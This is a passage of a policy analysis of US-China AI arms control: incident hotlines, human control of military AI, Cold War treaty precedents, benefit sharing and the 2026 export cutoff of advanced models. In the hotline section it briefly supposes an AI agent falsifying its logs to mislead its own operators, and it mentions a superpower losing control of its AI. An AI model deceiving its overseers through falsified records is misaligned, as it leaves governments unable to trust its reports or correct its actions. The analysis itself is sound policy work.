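The hard case is when state A deliberately launches a cyberattack on state B and reports it as an accident. Let *p* be the probability that A's message is true, *D* the harm to B of a needless war, and *L* the harm to B of standing down after a deliberate attack. B is better off believing the message when *p* exceeds *L*/(*D* + *L*). That threshold is 50% if *L* equals *D*, and 90% if *L* is nine times *D*.

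Small lies do limited damage. B learns to discount A's messages, and A loses a tool it needs when it has a real accident. But the risk of losing that tool does little to deter a state planning one decisive blow, because it does not expect to need the channel afterwards. Rising hostility also lowers *p*, so B may disbelieve even an honest message in the crisis where it matters most. The channel keeps most of its benefit despite silence and minor deception, but one lie that covers a first strike could do more harm than the channel had ever prevented.

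B can protect itself by delaying retaliation for a few hours while it investigates a message, without trusting the message or lowering its defences. This makes *L* much smaller. When *L* is a ninth of *D*, B should wait even if the message has only slightly more than a 10% chance of being true. An honest A can help by handing over technical evidence, or by shutting down the agent while B watches the intrusion stop. However, an agent that falsifies its logs could lead A to pass on false evidence in good faith.

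War on the Rocks accepts that confidence-building measures are unlikely to deter aggression, but notes that a departure from the expected pattern can serve as early warning. If a state that has reported minor incidents for years suddenly stops, its rival has reason to look more closely.

### The Cold War precedents

The United States and the Soviet Union set up a hotline in 1963, after the Cuban Missile Crisis had brought them close to nuclear war. According to War on the Rocks, Washington used it during the Arab-Israeli wars of 1967 and 1973 to keep Moscow from misjudging its actions. In 1972 the two countries signed the Incidents at Sea Agreement to reduce the risk of maritime crises. In 1987 they agreed to open Nuclear Risk Reduction Centers in the US State Department and the Soviet defence ministry.

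These arrangements outlasted the Soviet Union and came to cover new subjects. In 2013 the United States and Russia extended the centres' work to cyber crises. On 31 October 2016, Barack Obama used the hotline to warn Vladimir Putin about interference in the American election through cyberspace. Because that warning concerned a deliberate act, it shows that states can also use a channel meant for accidents to make threats and protests.

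Nobody can count the wars that these measures prevented, but the record shows that bitter rivals can agree on them and keep them for decades. One clear failure is the Vienna Document, whose latest version dates from 2011 and which provides for European and North American states to share information about their armed forces. Russia was still taking part when it invaded Ukraine, and in 2023 it announced that it would stop sharing. The exchange did not prevent a deliberate war, and Russia could leave it easily because it was voluntary.

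China has also closed channels when relations soured. Beijing suspended its military hotline with Washington in August 2022, after Nancy Pelosi, then Speaker of the US House of Representatives, visited Taiwan. The two sides agreed in November 2023 to reopen it but made limited use of it, according to UA.News' *US and China agree to develop crisis communication*. Talks on safety at sea under a 1998 agreement also stopped in August 2022 and resumed only in April 2024, according to UA.News' *US and China agree on agenda for maritime working groups in 2027*. This is a more serious weakness than cheating, because Beijing suspended the hotline during a crisis over Taiwan, the kind of situation in which the danger of a misread incident is greatest.

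An AI accident may begin inside a private company that has not told its government about it, whereas Cold War naval captains knew when their ships had nearly collided. Triolo says both countries would first have to make their main AI companies report serious incidents, then agree on which ones are serious enough to pass on.

### What Washington and Beijing have agreed

American officials now call AI "super intelligence", or SI. Trump prefers the term because he thinks "artificial" makes the technology sound fake. An "SI incident" in an American statement can therefore involve any AI system, not just a superintelligence in the usual sense. According to The Korea Times, the White House said in September that Xi had agreed to use the new term. China's own list of the summit's results, in Xinhua's *China and the United States reach eight deliverables and understandings* (2026), uses "AI" throughout.

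The two governments have put only a few commitments in writing. In 2024 they agreed on "the need to maintain human control over the decision to use nuclear weapons". In September 2026 each published its own account of the Washington summit. Both accounts include a communication channel for AI incidents and an AI dialogue, with another exchange due by the end of November. China's account adds that the two armed forces will conclude a memorandum on crisis communication "as soon as possible".

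That agreement took several months. Trump and Xi had decided in May to launch talks on AI, and *US and China reportedly set to have artificial intelligence talks in September* (Washington Examiner, 2026) described the planned round as the first under the Trump administration. Officials had also met in 2024. The US Treasury Secretary, Scott Bessent, and the Chinese vice premier, He Lifeng, held the new round in New York just before the summit. *The U.S. and China are quietly talking AI guardrails* (Roytburg, 2026) reports that the American side proposed a mechanism for notifying each other of AI incidents that affect national security. Days later, Trump wrote that he wanted to leave AI "exactly where it is" and that China agreed.

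The most recent understanding is known only from American accounts. Trump and Xi met again in Shenzhen on 19 November. Bessent said the next day that they had agreed people should always be involved in military decisions made with AI, according to The Straits Times' *Trump, Xi agreed that military AI decisions should involve humans, Bessent says*. VOA reports that no written statement released after the talks included this. In China's account, Xinhua's *Xi meets Trump, calling for continued efforts to steer China-U.S. relations* (2026), Xi called for AI to remain under human control, but the article does not mention military decisions.

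Trump also announced that he and Xi would set up "joint guardrails" but gave no details, according to KJZZ's *Trump touts meeting with Xi and Putin but offers few results* (2026). The two leaders and Putin issued a written declaration in Shenzhen that promises talks on reducing nuclear risks. Its full text, in Xinhua's *China-Russia-U.S. Heads of State Declaration toward Peace* (2026), does not mention AI.

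Bessent's wording can be read in at least two ways. He first spoke of human involvement in "any military decisions" that AI makes, which would cover a drone's choice of target. He then said that no "major military operation" should begin without a person, which would let a drone choose its target as long as somebody had ordered the wider operation. Udinmwen (2026) points out in *Trump and Xi agreed to keep humans in charge of military AI* that neither government has explained how the understanding will work.

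Even a clear commitment to keep people involved in military decisions would be harder to sustain than an incident channel, because involving people slows those decisions. An army that secretly automated its decisions might act faster than one that kept its word, so each side would have more reason to cheat and to check on the other. The 2024 statement on nuclear weapons is easier to keep, because a government has its own reasons not to let a machine launch its missiles, whatever its rival does.

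VOA (2026), citing Reuters, reports that the incident channel was not yet working in mid-November. Communication still ran mostly through direct contact between senior officials. Bessent said on 10 November that the two sides also expected to exchange good practice on testing advanced models before release, according to Head Topics' *Scott Bessent Previews US-China AI Dialogue Ahead of Shenzhen Talks* (2026).

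The older military talks are going better. Global Times' *China, US hold military maritime safety talks in Shanghai* (2026) reports that Chinese and US officers discussed safety at sea and in the air the week of the Shenzhen summit. A working group on crisis communication had met in Washington on 2 and 3 November. Global Times calls that the group's fourth meeting, while UA.News calls it the first, perhaps because it was the first since the September summit.

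### The Geneva talks on autonomous weapons

According to The Science Diplomat's *U.N. advances autonomous weapons rules without committing to a treaty* (2026), a wider group of governments agreed on 21 November 2026 to start developing international rules for weapons that can select and attack targets without a person's decision. The agreement, reached at a UN arms conference in Geneva, followed 13 years of discussion. Experts have two years to draw up a text.

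The governments left open whether the rules will be legally binding. The United States had proposed a five-year path to a non-binding agreement, and Russia has also resisted binding rules. Their reluctance is easier to understand because the rules, unlike a hotline, would limit what an army may use. Everyone would benefit from keeping machines from escalating a clash by themselves, but an army that obeys the rules while its enemy cheats could lose a battle. The argument that a hotline needs little verification therefore does not apply to these rules.

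### Talks that become an end in themselves

War on the Rocks concedes that negotiating confidence-building measures can become an end in itself and distract governments from the practical security benefits. Thirteen years of discussion before anyone starts drafting lends some weight to this common complaint. Leaders can present each meeting as an achievement, as US-China diplomacy in 2026 illustrates. Trump and Xi held three summits between May and November without getting an incident channel to work.

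War on the Rocks replies that well-scoped efforts to help rivals communicate, especially in a crisis, are often better than nothing. Others expect even less. Chris McGuire, the former National Security Council official, thinks the September results may already be close to the most the relationship can support. Melanie Sisson of the Brookings Institution did not expect a breakthrough in November, but thought even a modest agreement could lay a foundation for later cooperation.

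The reply is persuasive only if the talks produce something officials can use. The AI channel would need technical staff at both ends, an agreed threshold for reporting, and companies that tell their governments when something goes wrong. The 1963 hotline proved useful within four years, when Washington turned to it during the 1967 Arab-Israeli war.

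## Seeking an advantage over rivals and outsiders

Some agreements attract a state because they would strengthen it against its rivals or stop them from overtaking it, whereas a hotline leaves each side as strong as it was before. Such a state may still keep its promises scrupulously, because it has decided that an agreement serves it better than unrestricted competition.

### Disarmament, stability and advantage

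Maurer (2018), in *The Purposes of Arms Control*, distinguishes three purposes, each of which rests on a different theory of why wars happen.

| Purpose | Supposed cause of war | What an agreement should do |
|---|---|---|
| Disarmament | Arms makers and other groups that promote war | Cut weapons and weaken those groups |
| Stability | Weapons that reward striking first | Limit those weapons and allow defensive ones |
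| Advantage | Aggressive states | Keep those states weaker than peaceful ones |

A state seeking an advantage can demand stricter limits on its rival than on itself, as the victors of World War I did with Germany in the Treaty of Versailles. It can also propose equal limits on something its rival does better. In AI, an equal cap on advanced chips would most restrict the country with the most chips, and a ban on publishing models would most restrict the country whose companies publish the most.

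A state that seeks an advantage over its rivals is not necessarily being cynical, because if aggressive states cause wars, keeping them weak prevents wars. But each of two rivals tends to regard the other as the aggressive one, so each can pursue an advantage and believe it is justified.

### The Anti-Ballistic Missile Treaty

In 1972 the United States and the Soviet Union signed a treaty limiting their defences against ballistic missiles. Maurer shows that American officials wanted it for incompatible reasons.

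Secretary of State William Rogers and Gerard Smith, the head of the arms control agency, wanted a stable nuclear balance. They thought missile defences would upset it, because a country that could shoot down its enemy's missiles might be tempted to strike first. Defense Secretary Melvin Laird and his deputy, David Packard, wanted an advantage, and believed that American electronics and computing would eventually produce far better defences than the Soviet Union could build. In March 1969 Laird proposed a system with a dozen sites.

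The Senate funded the first phase only on the vice president's casting vote, so Laird and Packard concluded that they would not get their dozen sites soon. They then backed a strict limit, which would hold the Soviet Union to roughly what Congress would fund for the United States. In April 1970 the United States proposed one or two sites for each side, and the Soviet Union accepted the idea. When Congress later seemed willing to fund more, the Defense Department demanded four American sites for every Soviet one. The Soviet Union insisted on equal limits, and the treaty allowed two sites each, later reduced to one.

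The department changed its preferred limit on missile defences as opinion in the Senate shifted, which shows that it was not motivated by a belief that these defences were dangerous in themselves.

The equal numbers also hid some concessions to Laird and Packard. The treaty permitted research into new kinds of defence and testing at agreed sites, although a complete ban on testing would have been easier to verify. It also let either side withdraw if its "supreme interests" were at stake, a clause that the Soviet negotiators considered unnecessary. The treaty gave supporters of stability immediate limits and supporters of advantage time to improve the technology. In the 1980s, supporters of disarmament embraced the treaty too, because they thought it made deep cuts in nuclear weapons possible. By the late 1990s many supporters of advantage thought the technology was ready, and in December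 2001 George W. Bush announced that the United States would withdraw.

Maurer's evidence comes mostly from the American side, so it explains how Washington combined its motives better than it explains why Moscow signed.

### Leaders that want to freeze their lead

A state that is ahead may sign an agreement because it doubts its lead will last. Henry Kissinger, then national security adviser, told President Nixon in 1969 that an arms agreement could preserve "'equality' at worst and a U.S. edge at best".

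In AI, a leading state with this motive would want a cap on training new models that let it keep using its existing ones. It would keep its export controls out of the bargain and insist on inspections strict enough to detect a rival secretly catching up. A state that proposes a limit just after exceeding it, and rejects any version that would require it to give something up, is probably protecting its lead.

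Many in Beijing see American calls for restraint as an attempt to gain an advantage over China, as the Global Times' attack on Dario Amodei showed. China's commerce ministry has also accused the United States of trying to monopolize the AI industry, according to KPBS's *Beijing hits back at Anthropic CEO's call to curb China's AI development* (2026).

The suspicion fits Amodei's proposal better than it fits American policy, since he coupled a slowdown with continued limits on China's access to chips. A government that wanted to freeze its lead by treaty would propose a cap, and Trump has refused one. Washington has relied on export controls, which can widen the gap without limiting American companies.

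### Laggards that want to catch up

A state that is behind could use an agreement to slow the leader down, by asking for limits on capabilities that only the leader is close to reaching. It could also use one to obtain technology the leader is withholding. It might offer promises about safety in return for chips, or ask for help with safety methods that are also useful for building better models.

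The people a state sends to the talks and the subjects they keep returning to are clues to whether it is there to get technology. A better test is whether it stays interested once the leading state rules out sharing it.

### What China wants from the talks

The United States and China held their first official AI dialogue in Geneva in 2024. The United States sent technical experts to discuss the gravest shared risks, while China sent diplomats who complained about US export controls. *How Trump Should Approach AI Talks With China*, a Council on Foreign Relations article by McGuire, concludes that Beijing sees safety talks as a way to close the gap with the United States. McGuire led US policy on AI and China under Biden, so he is well placed to describe the American side.

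He also finds the attitude in the writing of leading strategists in China's army, who have called arms control a "struggle" in which great powers protect their advantages and have argued that concessions to Washington contributed to the Soviet Union's decline. Mark Beall, a former Pentagon AI official, heard a similar view in Beijing. In Townhall's *Trump Has the Cards for an AI Deal With China*, he recalls that when he remarked that nuclear coordination between Washington and Moscow took more than a decade to build, a Chinese counterpart replied, "That did not end well for the Soviet Union." The people he met complained about export controls, limits on remote access to computing and the blacklisting of Chinese companies, then asked to talk about managing risk instead of competition.

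Beall does not conclude that their concern about risk was fake. He writes that many of them understood that a dangerous model threatens both countries no matter who builds it. He wants the United States to keep its export controls and its Pax Silica supply-chain pact, and to cooperate only on dangers that neither government can handle alone.

In *Trump and Xi Should Tackle a Previously Impossible AI Conversation*, a commentary for the Carnegie Endowment, Singer (2026) gives almost the same account of Geneva but thinks China has changed since. Shanghai AI Lab now runs its own tests for extreme risks, and Jack Clark, a co-founder of Anthropic, said the lab's results were similar to his company's. This is good evidence that Chinese researchers take the risks seriously, but weaker evidence of what their government would give up to reduce them.

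Chinese officials tend to see the danger as coming from abroad. KPBS reports that Chen Yixin, the minister of state security, warned in September of AI in the hands of "hostile forces" and of foreign models that can find software vulnerabilities at scale. He also accused "certain nations" of using their advantage in AI to hinder innovation elsewhere. In Xinhua's *AI not monopoly of major countries or arena of confrontation* (2026), Mao Ning of the foreign ministry called AI a challenge that humanity must face together. Both officials' statements fit the view of Kendra Schaefer, an analyst at the consultancy Trivium, who says in Trivium China Podcast's *China Isn't Ignoring AI risk. It's rejecting America's Version of It* that Beijing takes AI risk seriously but does not accept that China's own progress is the problem.

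If so, China could sincerely want safety talks and still refuse to slow down. It could also regard export controls as a safety issue, since they leave it more exposed to American models. Lizzi Lee of the Asia Society told KPBS that each country wants to stop the other from establishing a technological chokepoint over it. She said Beijing would naturally ask what cooperation on safety is supposed to look like while Washington restricts China's access to computing.

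In November 2026, hours before Trump's delegation left for Asia, the United States tightened its rules on remote access to advanced chips, according to the Los Angeles Times' *A divided Trump team closes ranks ahead of AI talks with China* (2026). The Shenzhen summit went ahead anyway, and by Bessent's account it produced an understanding on military AI. Beijing therefore probably wants other things besides relief from export controls. The summit is only limited evidence of this, though, because nothing the two sides are known to have discussed would have slowed China's AI development.

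McGuire and Singer agree more about policy than about motives. Both would reject a deal that traded chips for safety promises, and both favour narrow talks about extreme risks. Singer expects such talks to be useful now, while McGuire thinks they can at most lay foundations until the United States has widened its lead enough to change China's calculations.

### Leading states that deny a technology to others

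Two rivals can both gain by keeping a dangerous technology away from everyone else. Rivals with this motive would demand rules that bind outsiders more tightly than themselves, and a promise from each other not to help allies get around those rules. Unequal terms would hint at this motive. Being willing to pressure allies would be stronger evidence, because it could strain those alliances.

The 1968 Treaty on the Non-Proliferation of Nuclear Weapons is the obvious precedent. Ireland and other countries had called for such a treaty since the 1950s, but Gibbons (2021) notes that the superpowers took longer to work out how the spread of nuclear weapons would affect them. Under the treaty, the existing nuclear powers promised not to help others get nuclear weapons. All other members promised never to seek them and accepted safeguards, but kept the right to peaceful nuclear energy.

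Some scholars describe the treaty as a grand bargain that most states joined willingly, because they preferred a world with few nuclear powers. Others describe it as a cartel that the superpowers imposed on everyone else. Coe and Vaynman (2015), in *Collusion and the Nuclear Nonproliferation Regime*, use a game-theoretic model to argue that it had to be both:

- A few states wanted the bomb whatever others did, so the superpowers had to coerce them.
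- The superpowers could afford this only because most states complied willingly.
- They had to act together, to share the cost and to stop either from exploiting the other's restraint.

Coe and Vaynman support the model with records of collusion in the treaty's negotiation and enforcement, and with data on how the superpowers reacted when states failed to join or comply. They conclude, contrary to earlier studies, that the regime substantially reduced the spread of nuclear weapons.

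Historians disagree about why the superpowers began to collude. Coe and Vaynman point to the trouble that France and China caused within their alliances after building their own bombs. Leopoldo Nuti, one of the reviewers in Maddux and Macdonald's *Article Review Forum 68* (2017), gives more weight to Soviet fears about West Germany and to the growth of the Soviet arsenal, which left both superpowers vulnerable and anxious to stabilise Europe. If Nuti is right, the superpowers worked together to deny other states the bomb as much because they feared war as because they wanted to keep their advantage. *Into the bargain*, a dissertation on the treaty, adds that superpower cooperation was necessary but not sufficient for the agreement, and that states without nuclear weapons wrote some of their own preferences into the text.

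Enforcement also gave way when it clashed with other goals, as it did with Pakistan, which later acquired nuclear weapons. Hal Brands, another of the reviewers, quotes Jimmy Carter's defence secretary, Harold Brown, as saying that Washington still objected to Pakistan's nuclear programme but would "set that aside for the time being".

A similar arrangement for AI would serve an interest that even McGuire thinks both countries share, which is preventing the release of models that could help terrorists make a biological weapon. But the conditions Coe and Vaynman describe would be harder to meet. Once a company publishes a model's weights (the numbers that determine how it behaves), anyone can copy the model, so a single uncooperative country could supply the rest of the world.

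That country might be China. According to Trivium, about 70% of the derivative models on the model-sharing site Hugging Face build on Chinese ones, and publishing its models has become part of China's geopolitical position. KPBS reports that Xi has promoted China as a pioneer of open-source AI and called for a governance framework among developing countries. He would damage that standing if he joined Washington in shutting those countries out.

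The two leaders would probably also exempt themselves. Werbach (2025), in *U.S.-China AI Cooperation Under Trump 2.0*, doubts that either would stop using AI to find new ways into an enemy's computers or to recruit spies. The leaders would be asking outsiders to give up tools they meant to keep themselves, and outsiders would want something in return.

### Signing to buy time, gather information or cheat

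A government can enter negotiations without wanting a lasting agreement. Laird and Packard used the missile treaty to hold back Soviet defences while American technology improved, without breaking its rules. A country short of chips could do something similar. McGuire estimates that China will produce only about 2% as much AI computing power as American firms in 2026. China would lose relatively little from a few years' limit on large training runs, and its chip industry would have time to grow.

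A state that wanted an agreement only to gain time would ask for a short one with an easy exit and no limits on research. The best evidence of this motive would be heavy investment in whatever the agreement did not restrict.

States can also use talks to learn about a rival. In *Renewed US-China AI dialogue serves US security interests* (Chow, 2026), Jeannette Chu, a former American export control official in Beijing, defends dialogue because it gives Washington "visibility into where China is going". She wants to understand China's successes, failures and vulnerabilities, and mentions exploiting the vulnerabilities. A state with this motive would ask for frequent expert meetings, visits and exchanges of test results, and its delegates would ask many more questions than they answered. To limit this, Singer proposes agreeing on what stays secret, such as how each side gets models to disclose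 sensitive data.

Neither motive rules out a useful agreement. Both states can learn from a meeting, and a state that is stalling still restrains itself in the meantime. A state that signs while planning to cheat is much more dangerous. The classic example is the Soviet biological weapons programme.

*The Biological Weapons Program of the Soviet Union* (Leitenberg, 2014) describes the Soviet Union's part in the treaty banning biological weapons. The United States announced the end of its offensive programme in November 1969, and Britain proposed the treaty. The Soviet Union opposed it at first, then changed its position in 1971. American and Soviet negotiators removed a ban on research and a provision for on-site inspection from the British draft. At the end of 1971, a few months before the treaty was signed in April 1972, the Soviet leadership approved a massive expansion of its biological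 weapons programme.

The programme grew to between 40 and 50 facilities and a large test site. At least seven or eight of the facilities were ready to start making thousands of tons of biological agents within a year of an order. Western governments got a detailed account only in October 1989, when the director of one of the laboratories defected to Britain. American and British leaders and officials then raised the matter with Moscow as many as fifteen times in little over a year. Mikhail Gorbachev, who knew about the programme, repeatedly denied that it existed.

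The lack of inspections would not have revealed the plan at the time, because the United States had also agreed to leave them out. Refusing inspectors is a warning sign, but governments also do it to save money or protect secrets. In this case the decisive evidence came from inside the programme, seventeen years after the signing.

Moscow was dishonest, but its motive is less clear. Washington had already given up its weapons, so the Soviet Union did not need the treaty to disarm its rival, although the treaty made it harder for the Americans to start again. Soviet leaders may also have suspected the Americans of cheating, because the FBI and the US Army had used a double agent to tell Moscow, falsely, that a secret American programme was continuing. Leitenberg interviewed former Soviet officials and scientists and concluded that this story did not affect Moscow's decision. If it had, the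 case would look less like bad faith and more like a trust dilemma.

A state would have similar opportunities to cheat on an AI agreement. A large data centre is hard to hide, but a few hundred researchers working on better algorithms would be at least as easy to conceal as a biology laboratory. An agreement that exempts research, as the biological weapons treaty did, would not restrict that work.

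### When both rivals can gain

Two states that each want an advantage can still reach an agreement if they disagree about the future. Suppose the leader is eight months ahead, McGuire's estimate of the American lead before the May 2026 summit, and each government cares only about the size of this gap. If the leader expects a gap of *x* months without an agreement, freezing the gap at eight months is worth 8 − *x* to it. If the laggard expects *y* months, the freeze is worth *y* − 8 to it.

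| Expectations without an agreement | *x* | *y* | Leader's gain | Laggard's gain |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Both expect the gap to shrink | 3 | 3 | +5 | −5 |
| Both expect it to grow | 18 | 18 | −10 | +10 |
| Each fears falling back | 3 | 18 | +5 | +10 |
| Each expects to gain ground | 18 | 3 | −10 | −5 |

If the two sides expect the same outcome from continued competition, a freeze would help one exactly as much as it hurt the other, so it can't please both. Both want a freeze when each is pessimistic about its own prospects, and neither does when each is confident, which resembles the situation in 2026. McGuire says China believes it can catch up, and he argues that tighter export controls could extend the American lead to 18 or 24 months.

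McGuire's plan is to make Beijing expect the American lead to grow, so that it wants limits. But if Washington expected the same, it would give up ten months of extra lead by agreeing to a freeze. It would then need another reason to sign, and McGuire offers only one, the danger that AI misuse poses to both countries.

That danger can make a deal possible even when both sides expect the same change in the gap. If both expect it to shrink to three months, the laggard will accept a freeze once it values the added safety more than the five months it would otherwise gain. The two sides need only a small shared benefit to accept an agreement that barely affects the gap, such as a channel for communicating about incidents.

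Rivals can also trade advantages they value differently. Maurer gives the example of the 1922 Washington Naval Treaty, which set American and Japanese battleship strength at ten to six. In return, the United States promised not to fortify its bases in the western Pacific, which gave Japan an advantage close to home. A similar trade of American chips for Chinese safety promises would be riskier, because China could abandon its promises after receiving chips that the United States could not take back.

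Maurer mentions that states can also reach an agreement because one side tricks the other, or because a politically weak leader accepts poor terms to win support at home. The losing side has a strong reason to leave once it discovers the trick or changes its leader.

Agreements that rest on opposite forecasts also tend not to last, because at most one of the forecasts can be right. The missile treaty lasted almost thirty years, partly because missile defences improved slowly. In AI, such forecasts may be tested within months. The Straits Times' *Five ways the US and China clash over AI* (2026) reports that Kimi K3, a model from the Chinese company Moonshot AI, performed almost as well as its leading American rivals.

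## Gaining access to technology, markets and shared wealth

Countries that do not lead in AI have little reason to help the leaders keep their position, and some will want something in return for accepting limits. An agreement can offer them chips, AI models, money or a market for their goods in exchange for restraint, safety checks, supplies such as minerals and chipmaking machines, or diplomatic loyalty. The 1968 Nuclear Non-Proliferation Treaty worked partly this way, since states that agreed not to acquire nuclear weapons kept the right to peaceful nuclear energy.

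The two sides of such a deal can disagree about how dangerous AI is, but each has to trust the other to keep providing what it promised. That is harder when one side can cut off what it provides within hours.

### Three forms of benefit sharing

*Options and Motivations for International AI Benefit Sharing* (Dennis, Manning et al., 2025) defines benefit sharing as efforts to support and speed up other countries' access to the economic or wider social benefits of AI. Some advocates want faster growth in poorer countries, some want those countries to be able to build and regulate AI for themselves, and some governments want foreign-policy gains. These motives can conflict, because a government that shares benefits to win another country's loyalty has little reason to help that country become independent.

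| What the leader shares | Examples | Attraction for the recipient | Main difficulties |
|---|---|---|---|
| Resources for building AI | Chips, cloud computing, data, training for engineers | It can build systems for its own needs | Each resource needs the others; leaders fear creating rivals |
| Access to finished systems | Cheaper subscriptions, export finance, open models | It avoids the cost of development | Misuse; poor internet access; sudden withdrawal |
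| Money | A share of profits or taxes, a global fund, company shares | It can buy whatever it needs most | Companies and voters resist; nobody agrees who should receive it |

A country that receives chips also needs electricity, data and engineers, and the engineers may leave. Dennis and colleagues cite a report that only a fifth of the AI researchers who trained in India stayed there. Several states could share the cost of a common pool of computing power, as European countries did for particle physics at the CERN laboratory. But chips can also be used to train a dangerous model, so a leading state may prefer to rent out computing power over the cloud, where it can watch for misuse and cut off a customer, or to supply chips whose use can be verified.

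Price is an obstacle to sharing finished systems. In January 2025 a ChatGPT Plus subscription cost $20 a month, or at least a fifth of the average income in low-income countries. OpenAI could charge less there, but customers elsewhere could disguise their location to get the lower price. About a third of the world's people also lack reliable internet access. Open models are free to download, but nobody can withdraw one that turns out to be dangerous.

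Money is the most flexible of the three, but recipients may doubt that it will arrive. Under one proposal, the Windfall Clause, AI companies would promise in advance to give away part of any profits above a very high threshold. Such a promise costs little at first, but a company may regret it later. OpenAI originally capped its investors' returns and assigned the excess to a non-profit organisation, but Dennis and colleagues note reports that it planned to drop the cap to attract investors. Governments have a poor record too. In 2023 only five of 31 rich donor countries exceeded the United Nations target of giving 0.7% of national income in aid.

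All three forms may also be redundant. If AI keeps getting cheaper and open models stay close to the best ones, most countries will get much of the benefit through ordinary trade, and a leader cannot persuade them to hold back by offering what they can already get elsewhere.

### Why a leading state would pay

A state that leads in AI might offer other countries benefits for accepting common safety rules. A state with a small AI industry may see those rules as a barrier to growth and hope to stay outside while everyone else complies. It has more reason to join if only members can get the best models. Dennis and colleagues compare this arrangement to Atoms for Peace, the American programme that promoted civilian nuclear technology while trying to limit its dangers.

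Some sharing is worthwhile even without a promise in return. The United States gives other governments, including China's, its data on objects in orbit, because a collision between satellites would endanger American ones too. Sharing AI that defends computer networks could be worthwhile for the same reason, if it stops attacks that would otherwise spread across borders.

A leader might also pay a rival not to race. Suppose a laggard has a 20% chance of winning a prize worth 100, and racing would cost it 5. Racing is therefore worth 15 to it on average, and it should accept any payment above that to stop. The leader would avoid a 20% chance of losing the prize, so it should be willing to pay up to 20, and more if ending the race also makes a disaster less likely. Even without that added benefit, both sides would gain from a payment between 15 and 20. But if the laggard sees only a 50% chance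 that the leader will pay, it will want a promise of more than 30, which exceeds the leader's limit of 20. The laggard would have reason to doubt the promise, since a state that has won the race may no longer need anyone's cooperation.

If the leader pays in advance with chips that raise the laggard's chance of winning from 20% to 30%, racing becomes worth 25 to the laggard, and the leader must offer more for its restraint. Dennis and colleagues cite models of AI competition in which sharing technology draws a laggard into a race it would otherwise have avoided. Paying with money is safer, although the laggard could use it to buy chips.

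Finally, a leader might pay for help against a rival. American controls on chip exports to China depend on cooperation from Taiwan, the Netherlands, Japan and South Korea. China also competes for partners, and lists "shared benefits" among the three principles of its Global AI Governance Initiative. The known American sums so far are small, and do not amount to a large-scale effort to buy restraint or loyalty. Washington announced a $100 million partnership for developing countries in 2024, and its export bank approved nearly $8 million between January 2020 and September 2023 to help foreign buyers purchase American AI. By comparison, a single training run could require $1 billion of computing by 2027, according to an estimate that Dennis and colleagues cite.

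A country that leads in AI could also use threats to secure an agreement while giving up less. Dennis and colleagues describe how a leader might restrict a technology that would otherwise have spread through trade, then offer to ease the restriction in return for an agreement. The other country would take on obligations in exchange for roughly what it would have had anyway. Or the leader could share its models generously, wait until hospitals and ministries depended on them, and then threaten to withdraw them.

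### The cutoff of June 2026

On 12 June 2026, the US Commerce Department ordered Anthropic to obtain a licence before exporting its two most advanced models, Mythos 5 and Fable 5, or giving any foreign person access to them. Mayer Brown's *Commerce Department Extends Export Controls to Advanced AI Models* (2026) calls the step unprecedented. The order applied to foreigners inside the United States, including Anthropic employees, so the company suspended access for everyone.

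*Anthropic's AI models are back online after a two-week government standoff* (Bove, 2026) reports that the government feared hostile users could get around the models' safeguards. In late June, the government let more than 100 American companies and federal agencies use Mythos. It lifted the controls on 30 June, and Anthropic said it would let federal officials test future models before release.

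The interruption lasted less than three weeks, and there is no sign that Washington used it to extract anything from other countries. But it applied to allies and adversaries alike. *The shutdown of Anthropic’s Mythos model sparks a global scramble* (Nolan, 2026) quotes politicians in Britain, France, Germany and Finland who all concluded that a foreign government could cut off their access. Al Carns, a British member of parliament, said that hospitals, companies and researchers had lost Fable 5 without warning. Canada's prime minister, Mark Carney, said "it is never a good idea to have one option", according to *The hidden risk of Trump's Anthropic crackdown* (Axios, 2026).

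Several of the French critics were running for president, so their alarm alone is weak evidence. Spending plans are better evidence, and some of them came before the cutoff, which therefore strengthened a motive that governments already had. The EU gets more than 80% of its technology and 70% of its cloud computing from outside the bloc. On 3 June the European Commission proposed to triple the EU's data centre capacity within five to seven years, as part of a package with a target of €422 billion of investment, though it had not settled how to finance the package. In *The Trump administration’s embargo on Anthropic’s latest models scorches its hopes*, Kerry (2026) counts 46 countries that are putting public money into about 135 projects to build AI under their own control.

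It may keep doing this long after the models' return. Kerry was acting US commerce secretary in 2013, when Edward Snowden leaked documents about American surveillance. The Obama administration responded with new safeguards and more openness, but foreign distrust persisted, and the EU's highest court has twice struck down arrangements for sending personal data to the United States.

A state that fears another cutoff can build its own systems or seek a guarantee of access. A guarantee would cost that state much less than building. But Washington would give up some freedom to withdraw a model quickly after discovering a dangerous flaw, the reason it gave for acting in June. It might more readily accept a requirement to treat allied users like American ones, because it could still shut a model down for everyone.

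### Four strategies for middle powers

A middle power is a state, such as Britain, Japan or Canada, that has significant economic or diplomatic influence but does not lead in frontier AI. These countries have the most to gain from a guarantee and at least some means of bargaining for one.

One strategy is to ally with a leading country. Forethought, a research organisation, thinks American companies are likely to develop superintelligence, but is unsure whether they will do so before China. The United States therefore needs help to beat China, so Forethought advises democratic middle powers to supply chips, chipmaking machines and diplomatic support, and to demand the same commercial terms as American companies in return. They could also host data centres for AI companies in exchange for guaranteed access, or buy large stakes in those companies. To make the demand credible, they would have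 to be willing to sell their chips and machines to China if the United States refused.

Forethought accepts that this threat is far outside mainstream politics. Carrying it out would also be dangerous, since a state that turned to China would depend on China instead and might lose American military protection. Allies would also have to secure lasting terms early, because the United States needs them less the further ahead it gets.

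Supporters of a ban on superintelligence call a weaker version of this strategy the "Vassal's Wager". A middle power that cannot compete sides with a superpower and hopes that the superpower will win the race, keep control of its AI and then respect its allies' independence. The middle power has little influence over any of these outcomes. If their chances were, for illustration, 60%, 80% and 80%, the bet would succeed only about 38% of the time.

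This is a good argument that middle powers are in a bad position, but not that they should refuse an alliance. A neutral country would suffer just as much if a superpower lost control of its AI, and it would have less reason to expect good treatment from the winner. Allying with a superpower is therefore a mistake only if another strategy offers better odds.

Middle powers could pool their leverage instead. Earlier in 2026, Carney proposed that Canada, Britain and European countries join with South Korea and Japan to share computing resources and use their companies in the AI supply chain as leverage, according to The Edge Singapore. Nolan reports that Sergey Lagodinsky, a German member of the European Parliament, has similarly called for the EU to pool computing with other middle powers.

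Computing is the weaker half of this idea. The United States and China control about 90% of the world's AI computing infrastructure, so all other countries together could pool only about a tenth. Sandra Wachter of the University of Oxford suggests that Europe build smaller, more efficient models, and doubts that closing a gap of a few percentage points would justify a race. Whether such models would be enough depends on how far the leaders pull ahead. The supply chain offers more leverage, because the leaders cannot easily replace the Dutch company ASML's machines. But the governments would have to act together, and the Elcano Royal Institute's *Pax Silica* argues that Europe has weakened its bargaining position by failing to agree on an industrial policy for chips. Forethought adds that having more strong powers could lead to more wars and more racing.

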